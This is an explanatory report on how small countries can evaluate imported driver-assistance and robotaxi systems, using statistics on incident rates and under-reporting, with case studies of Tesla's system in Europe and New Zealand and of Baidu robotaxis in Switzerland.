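Fixing a flaw like Hachioji's requires a new version of the software, but the local evidence was gathered on the old one. Companies also update their systems when nothing has gone wrong. Waymo's record has the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2026 the company had just begun driving its sixth-generation system in a new Hyundai model with specialists aboard, so a ministry that orders cars next year may get a vehicle that drove few or none of the 270 million miles.

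The ministry can discount the old version's record, as it did the record from the foreign country. If an update only corrects one speed limit in the map, the old record might keep nearly 100% of its weight. Retraining the part that detects other road users might cut that weight to half or less, and new sensors might cut it further. These weights are also judgements, and the company should have to justify them before each release.

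The company can also release a new version to a few cars first. Five of the 50 cars would drive about 25,000 km in a month and, at a rate of once every 500 km, brake hard about 50 times. If they braked hard 100 times with the new version, the company could withdraw it before it reached the other 45 cars. Injury crashes would be too rare to use for this comparison, since the ministry would expect the five cars to have one about every five years.

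An urgent fix shouldn't have to wait a month. The company could install it at once if it tells the ministry the same day and keeps the affected cars off the road in the meantime. Every crash report should include the software version so that people can later work out which version had the problem.

### Incidents nobody reports

All of these rules depend on the ministry hearing about incidents. A US federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, which improves American crash figures. Many countries have no such rule, and even an active authority misses some incidents. MLIT reports one accident or incident related to automation in Japanese trials in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024, and attributes the rise to the growing number of trials. It says these are only the cases it knows about. The counts also come without the distances driven, so they cannot be used to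 calculate a rate.

Under-reporting weakens the rule of three. If the ministry hears about a share *s* of incidents, a record with no reports shows only that

rate < 3 / (*s* × *n*)

If every incident is reported, 3 million km without a report puts the incident rate below 1 per million km. If only one incident in four is reported, the upper limit is 4 per million km, far above the baseline of 0.6. A lack of reports from a place with little oversight is therefore weak evidence of safety.

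The ministry can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing reports from two sources. Suppose the company lists 20 incidents in a year and a telephone line for residents collects 10, 5 of which are also on the company's list. The company reported half of the incidents that residents reported. If it also reported half of the incidents that residents did not report, there were about 40 in all, and 15 of them are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both sources are likely to report an obvious incident, such as a car blocking the main street, and may both miss a car that slides into a ditch at night.

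Hospitals, tow-truck drivers, insurers and the police can supply further lists. The contract should require the company to report each month how far its vehicles drove on each type of road, and to keep the sensor recordings from every sudden stop, lane departure and collision. An official can pick a few days at random and compare the recordings with the company's reports. This check takes a few hours a month and some training, which even a small ministry can probably manage.

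If the ministry revokes permits over minor incidents such as scratched bumpers, companies will stop reporting them, and so will operators who fear for their jobs. The ministry could instead treat a prompt report of a minor incident as routine and save heavy penalties for incidents it discovers itself.

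## Approving imported systems in a small country

A ministry can require a staged release only if the law lets it refuse the cars, and whether it can refuse them depends on how they enter the country. Small countries let in systems that nobody has validated for local conditions, mostly driver assistance in private cars. Driverless taxis usually need a local permit, and some small countries test them more strictly than large ones do.

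### Four ways into a country

Type approval is an authority's certificate that a vehicle model or system meets set requirements. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's approval. The widest such arrangement is a UN agreement from 1958. Each member chooses which of the agreement's technical regulations to apply, and must then accept anything another member approves under them. A member can block vehicles that don't match the approved type, but it normally can't reject an approved model on the grounds that its own roads are icy. The new UN rules for driverless vehicles could bring Level 4 systems into this arrangement in 2027, although each country would keep its own traffic law.

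In the EU, a full approval from one member state is valid in all of them. There are exceptions for vehicles made in small numbers. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, keeps a list of other states' small-series approvals that it has refused to recognize.

New Zealand is the clearest example of one-sided acceptance. It admits cars built to European, Japanese, American or Australian standards, whether or not those places accept anything in return. Under American standards, makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards, according to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. A country that accepts those standards may be relying on tests that no authority has checked.

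Singapore requires driverless vehicles to pass local trials before it grants a permit. A vehicle has to pass tests on a closed circuit before it drives on public roads with a safety operator. In September 2025 the Land Transport Authority chose two local transport companies, Grab and ComfortDelGro, to run shuttles in the Punggol district with technology from the Chinese developers WeRide and Pony.ai. A good record in Guangzhou may help a company get into the trials, but its vehicles still have to pass them.

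Some systems enter without any specific approval. Australia is planning a national safety law for automated vehicles, but it starts at Level 3, where the system takes over the driving. *Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanenblatt, Dorman and colleagues, 2026) explains that driver assistance falls outside the legal meaning of "automated". A software update can therefore add new driver assistance to a car already on the road without such approval.

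| Route | Who tests | On which roads | What the importing state can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | The maker and the first country's authority | Test tracks and roads that those two choose | A whole regulation, or vehicles that don't match the approved type |
| One-sided acceptance | A foreign authority, or only the maker | Foreign roads | A whole foreign standard |
| Local permit | The company, under local supervision | A local track, then local streets | Any vehicle, street, hour or weather |
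| No specific approval | The maker | Wherever the maker chooses | Nothing beforehand, though it can act after a problem appears |

### Tesla's driving system in Europe

Tesla's driver assistance system can steer, brake and change lanes in cities and on highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. Tesla used to call the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

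On April 10, 2026, RDW approved the system for use in the Netherlands. Parts of it don't fit the existing rules, so RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers new technology. Under this article, the maker must show that the system is at least as safe as the current rules require (Traficom, 2026). The approval is provisional and at first applied only to Dutch roads. According to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, a driver would probably have had to switch the system off at the border. Other member states can recognize the approval early or wait for an EU vote.

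#### What the Dutch authority tested

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. The authority carried out over 1,000 of its own test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, some of it in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe. Electrek (2026) adds that the programme included over 4,500 track scenarios and that Tesla had to document more than 400 requirements.

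Few small countries could match this programme. But RDW has not published results for ice, gravel or individual countries, and says it cannot always share details because some are commercially sensitive. An Estonian official who relies on the public figures can't tell how much of the 1.8 million km, if any, was on snow.

RDW compared test cars using the system with the newest Teslas that didn't have it. People who drive test cars may pay closer attention than owners who have used the system without trouble for three months. In April RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but after a parliamentary debate in June it said only that the system was "at least as safe".

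By about that time, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven some 24 million km using the system without what RDW calls a "relevant" incident. If every such incident was reported, the rule of three puts the rate below one per 8 million km. That is encouraging, but the cars averaged only about 600 km each, all in spring and early summer, so the record includes no winter driving. It also depends partly on the drivers, as with any driver assistance system.

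#### Who recognized the approval and who objected

Lithuania and Estonia were the first to follow the Netherlands in permitting Tesla FSD. *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (Herger, 2026) also lists Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Croatia, Latvia, Slovakia, Slovenia and the Czech Republic. Italy joined them later in November (Chen, 2026, *Tesla’s assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy*).

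Estonia accepted Tesla's supervised self-driving system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility, although speeding remained a concern, according to an official there quoted in Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). Denmark's road authority also stressed the driver's responsibility. Holding the driver responsible helps settle who is at fault after a crash, but it doesn't show that a driver can catch the system's mistakes on an icy road.

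Sweden was more resistant. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. The agency that casts Sweden's vote had also raised concerns but was still working out its position in June. Norway has no vote, but Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Norway Update* (2026) reports that the Norwegian authority planned to ask how the approval had taken "typical Nordic conditions" into account.

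The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organization in Brussels, opposed early recognition. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* urges governments to wait for real-world evidence from Dutch roads and for public answers from someone other than Tesla. ETSC also cites a Reuters report that Tesla had shown European regulators misleading safety data. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected its data and had its own experts review the statistics.

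#### Ice, bends and road signs

Nordic regulators raised concerns about Tesla's system in emails reported in Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*. Jukka Juhola of Traficom asked whether Tesla was really introducing "hands-free driving also on icy 80 km/h roads", and others asked how the system would handle moose. Some regulators were also impressed, and a Danish official wrote that the cars had performed very well in Copenhagen's rush hour.

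Traficom's published assessment is the best example of a small country checking a foreign approval against its own roads. Traficom doesn't dispute that the system could prevent accidents, and notes that it has coped with difficult weather elsewhere and can drive without lane markings. The agency's main concern is whether a driver can take over in time, because a driver whose hands are off the wheel first has to reach for it, and the wheel may be turning.

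Suppose a car 1.9 m wide is in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, with 0.8 m to spare on each side. If it starts to slide sideways at 1 metre per second, the driver has 0.8 seconds before it starts to leave the lane. Taking half a second to reach for the wheel would use up most of that time. Dutch drivers would take just as long to reach for the wheel, but they drive on ice less often.

Traficom also examined overtaking on two-way roads with hills and bends, because Tesla's manual says the system does not work optimally on sharp bends. A car doing 100 km/h needs about 14 seconds to pass a 25 m truck doing 80 km/h, if it pulls out 25 m behind the truck and moves back in 25 m ahead of it. In that time, the car and an oncoming vehicle at the same speed would each cover about 400 m, so the system needs about 800 m of clear road. An authority should ask how far away the system can detect an oncoming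 car, and what it does when a hill hides the road ahead.

The debate about local signs was mostly about speed. Tesla's system finds the speed limit from its cameras and map data, and at first a driver could let it go up to 50% over the limit. One justification was that the system sometimes gets the limit wrong and would otherwise drive too slowly. EVMagz reports that Tesla had described Sweden as a valuable proving ground because of its varied signs, narrow roads and winters.

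Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved changes in November that cut the margin by which drivers can set the system above the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, this lowers the highest setting from 120 km/h to 88 km/h. But the margin applies to the limit the system detects. Finland lowers many 100 km/h limits to 80 km/h for the winter. If snow covers the sign and the map still has the summer limit, the car could drive at 110 km/h in an 80 km/h zone.

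Finland recognized the Dutch approval on November 10, seven months after RDW granted it. EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports that the system had a new name by then, and that the speed margin now resets to zero whenever the car restarts. Traficom warned that snow, slush and dirt can still interfere with the system, and said the timing of the approval would let drivers get used to the system before the hardest part of winter.

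This winter will therefore provide some of the missing evidence. About 6,500 Finnish cars had suitable hardware in June. If all of them used the system as much as the Dutch cars did, they would cover nearly 8 million km in 20 weeks. No reported incidents over that distance would put the incident rate below about 0.4 per million km, provided that every incident is reported to Finland. Traficom should ask Tesla to report kilometres on snow and ice separately, because 8 million km on ploughed and salted roads would provide little evidence of how the system performs on snow and ice.

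#### The EU vote

EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, which together must have 65% of the EU's population. *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (The Star, 2026) reports that two committee meetings passed without a vote and that the next is on December 15. Germany's transport minister supports approval, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). However, *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission still requires further safety changes before approval.

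The twelve states that allow the system have a little under 30% of the EU's population, and Germany would bring the total to about 47%. The three Baltic states together have only 1.4%, so their early recognition gave Tesla new markets but added little to the population count. Recognizing the approval also doesn't commit a state to vote for it.

If the vote succeeds, the approval will apply across the EU about three weeks later. Traficom expects the EU to change its rules over the following two years or so to let every manufacturer use the same technology. ETSC's *Letter Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that a closed committee would in effect decide the future of assisted driving. If the vote fails, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and the national approvals based on it end too. Early recognition is therefore easier to reverse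 than most approvals, though thousands of drivers may be paying for the system by then.

### The same system in New Zealand

Tesla released FSD (Supervised) to owners in New Zealand and Australia in September 2025, about seven months before the Dutch decision. New Zealand has no equivalent of the Article 39 procedure. It checks that a car met an accepted standard when it entered the country, and appears to have no separate approval for driver assistance added later by software update. The driver remains responsible, as in Estonia.

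New Zealand's roads differ from Dutch ones at least as much as Finland's do. People drive on the left, roughly a third of the network is unsealed, and country roads often narrow to one-lane bridges where arrows show which direction gives way. Tesla may have tested the system thoroughly on such roads, but nobody had to prove that to a New Zealand authority beforehand.

New Zealand cannot simply rely on the Dutch results. RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so officials would first have to find out how New Zealand's version relates to either of them. New Zealand also had no vote it could use to press for a lower speed margin.

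If the system makes driving safer, the faster route has given New Zealanders that benefit for longer. ETSC says independent research has found no evidence that assisted driving of this kind improves safety, while RDW says correct use contributes to safety. A country with early access could help settle this by comparing crash claims for the same models with and without the system, though with few cars it might take several years to find a difference.

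### Chinese robotaxis in eastern Switzerland

A company can't introduce a driverless service as quietly as a software update, because it has to put cars on the street. In October 2025 PostBus, the public company that runs buses to many Swiss villages, announced a plan to bring Baidu's robotaxis to the cantons of St. Gallen, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden. The service, called AmiGo, would have up to 25 cars. Safety drivers were to start test drives in December 2025, with regular service by early 2027. Much of the area is more like the rural county than like Wuhan, with hill farms, narrow lanes and snowy winters.

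China doesn't belong to the 1958 agreement, so Switzerland doesn't automatically recognise Baidu's Chinese permits. Since March 2025, Swiss law has allowed driverless vehicles on officially approved routes if an operator monitors them from a control centre. Baidu and PostBus therefore have to test on the roads they want to serve, and the authorities can refuse or restrict a route. Luxembourg also started with a test permit when it admitted Pony.ai in 2025.

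Local trials can show whether a car makes room for a milk truck on a snowy lane, but they cover too little distance to show that it rarely injures people. If 25 cars each drove 50,000 km in a year without an injury crash, that would only put the injury crash rate below 2.4 per million km. The Swiss authorities would still need Baidu's safety record from China, and would have to give it less than full weight.

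The trials could also miss a failure of the whole network. The Wuhan outage of March 2026, which stranded at least 100 of Baidu's cars, happened a few months after the Swiss tests were due to begin. Even a year of perfect driving in Appenzell would not have revealed that risk. PostBus should find out which of Baidu's servers its cars depend on, what the cars do when those servers fail, and whether its own staff can clear them from the road. As the customer, PostBus can write the answers into a contract, but a ministry has no such contract with a company that sells cars directly to the public.

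### The argument that small countries inherit untested systems

Critics of imported approvals could put their case like this:

1. The approval rests on evidence from conditions elsewhere.
2. Local conditions differ in ways that affect safety.
3. The importing country lacks the data, staff or bargaining power to check the difference.
4. It therefore admits a system that nobody has validated for its conditions.

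Even if the argument is sound, the system may be safe, but someone should find out before a whole country starts using it.

**Foreign evidence.** The premise that small countries approve systems on foreign evidence is largely true for Tesla's system in Estonia, because Estonia relied on a Dutch decision. It is perhaps not entirely true, since some of the European test driving could have taken place in the Baltic or Nordic countries. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, had let Tesla's own drivers test there for several years. The premise is false for Singapore's shuttles and for any Swiss service that completes its local trials. It may be true for New Zealand, but there is no public approval file to confirm it.

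When several countries recognize the same approval, their decisions also add less evidence than they seem to. Eleven countries have accepted RDW's decision, but most of the testing behind it was done only once. If RDW overlooked something, each country that relied only on its file has overlooked it too.

Belgium's roads and weather are so similar to the Netherlands' that repeating the Dutch tests there would probably waste money, but Estonia has thousands of kilometres of gravel road and much colder winters. In *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*, Alvarez (2026) quotes RDW's Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who argued that because the system is suitable for the Netherlands, it could be used in all road conditions. Dutch streets are a demanding test of how a system handles narrow spaces and cyclists, but a poor one of how it handles moose, long overtaking manoeuvres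 and packed snow.

With driver assistance, a human driver who knows the local roads can anticipate some hazards, such as a tractor that pulls out every morning. That knowledge helps much less in a sudden slide, when the driver has under a second to act. An authority therefore has to assess, for each condition, whether it can rely on the driver.

A small country can review an imported system seriously, as Finland did. Its officials questioned Tesla and RDW for months, although the system would run on only 0.24% of Finnish passenger cars. They had some bargaining power because Tesla wanted recognition in Finland and votes in Brussels. The lower speed margin came after months of Nordic objections and before Finland's decision, but nobody outside the talks can tell how far the objections caused it.

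A country outside the EU, or one with a few hundred eligible cars, would have less influence. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) points out that even Europe has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates crashes and publishes its findings. A small state may therefore have nobody with the skills to explain an unusual crash.

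#### When relying on a larger regulator makes sense

Having two people repeat RDW's 3,000 hours of testing, at €60 an hour each, would cost €360,000 in labour alone. That is about €55 for each eligible car in Finland, but €720 per car in a country with 500 eligible cars. Spending a tenth as much, €36,000, on tests with ice, gravel and local signs would probably teach the authority more than a full repeat.

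A small country can sensibly rely on a larger regulator for whatever stays the same across borders, such as the strength of the brakes or the camera that checks whether the driver is awake. But it must be able to see the test results and trust the authority behind them. A manufacturer can choose which EU country's authority to apply to, which gives authorities a reason to be accommodating. There is no public evidence that this influenced RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, but publishing the test results would help reassure people.

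A country's size is also a poor guide to how strictly it regulates. Singapore, with about 6 million people, tests driverless vehicles before they carry passengers, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars. Rwanda made Zipline show how its drones would reach a required level of safety. Singapore and Rwanda could refuse a service because their laws required permission first. But Singapore is rich and compact, and the vehicles it tests are not driven in snow, so its approval would be of limited use to Finland.

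The argument holds for driver assistance that enters the country through recognition of a foreign approval or through a software update, if local roads differ in ways nobody has checked. It does not hold for most driverless services with a local permit, provided that the trials cover the difficult roads and seasons.

### What an authority should demand

Existing laws support some of the demands a small authority should make, but the information often goes to the regulator that granted the approval rather than to the importer.

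| Demand | What to ask for | Support in existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The complete document, not a summary | EU rules require it for fully automated vehicles |
| Results by condition | Distances and failures on ice, gravel, bends and local signs | Weak, since approval files contain trade secrets |
| Local trials | Supervised driving in the hardest season | Strong in Singapore and Switzerland for driverless vehicles, optional in EU recognition |
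| Notice of updates | A description of each change and the tests repeated | UN rules cover software updates, but the maker deals with the approving authority |
| Incident data | Monthly reports with distances and software versions | RDW receives monthly reports on Tesla's system |
| A liable party | A named company with insurance and a local address | Planned in Australia for automated vehicles; with driver assistance, the driver is usually responsible |
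| Power to suspend | A way to stop the system within hours | Strong under local permits, limited to specific grounds under mutual recognition |

Test results broken down by condition are the hardest to get and probably the most useful. An authority can offer to keep them confidential, as RDW does, and publish only a summary. If Tesla could show 200,000 km on Nordic ice with few interventions, much of the Finnish concern would disappear, and the company would have little reason to hide the figure.

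Australia's planned law is a useful model for liability. It would make a company, the "automated driving system entity", responsible for safety throughout the system's life. The test is influence over safety-critical decisions, so a software supplier or a remote monitoring firm could qualify even if it didn't build the car. Ministers have agreed to allow limited deployment from 2027, after missing the original target of 2026. A country that can't wait for such a law can name the responsible company in each permit.

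Driver assistance is harder to regulate because there is often no permit to attach conditions to. EU states can require changes to a system as a condition of recognising it early. Elsewhere, a government could require makers to notify it before they switch on any feature that allows hands-free driving. This would take a short rule and a few staff, and it would give officials time to ask how the feature handles gravel roads before the update arrives.

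Small countries can also share the work of testing. Finland could test on ice, Estonia on gravel and Denmark among cyclists, using the same software version and the same definition of a failure. Each would pay for a third of the tests and could use all of the results. A joint request from several countries is harder for a company to ignore than a request from one country with a market of 500 cars.

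To suspend a system, an authority needs a technical way to have it switched off as well as the legal power to order it. Tesla already has to offer its system in some countries and not others, so it can presumably disable it by location. An authority should ask the company to demonstrate this before launch by disabling the system in one test car after receiving an order on a Sunday evening. It should also ask whether the company can switch the system off in a single region during an ice storm and leave it running in the rest of the country.
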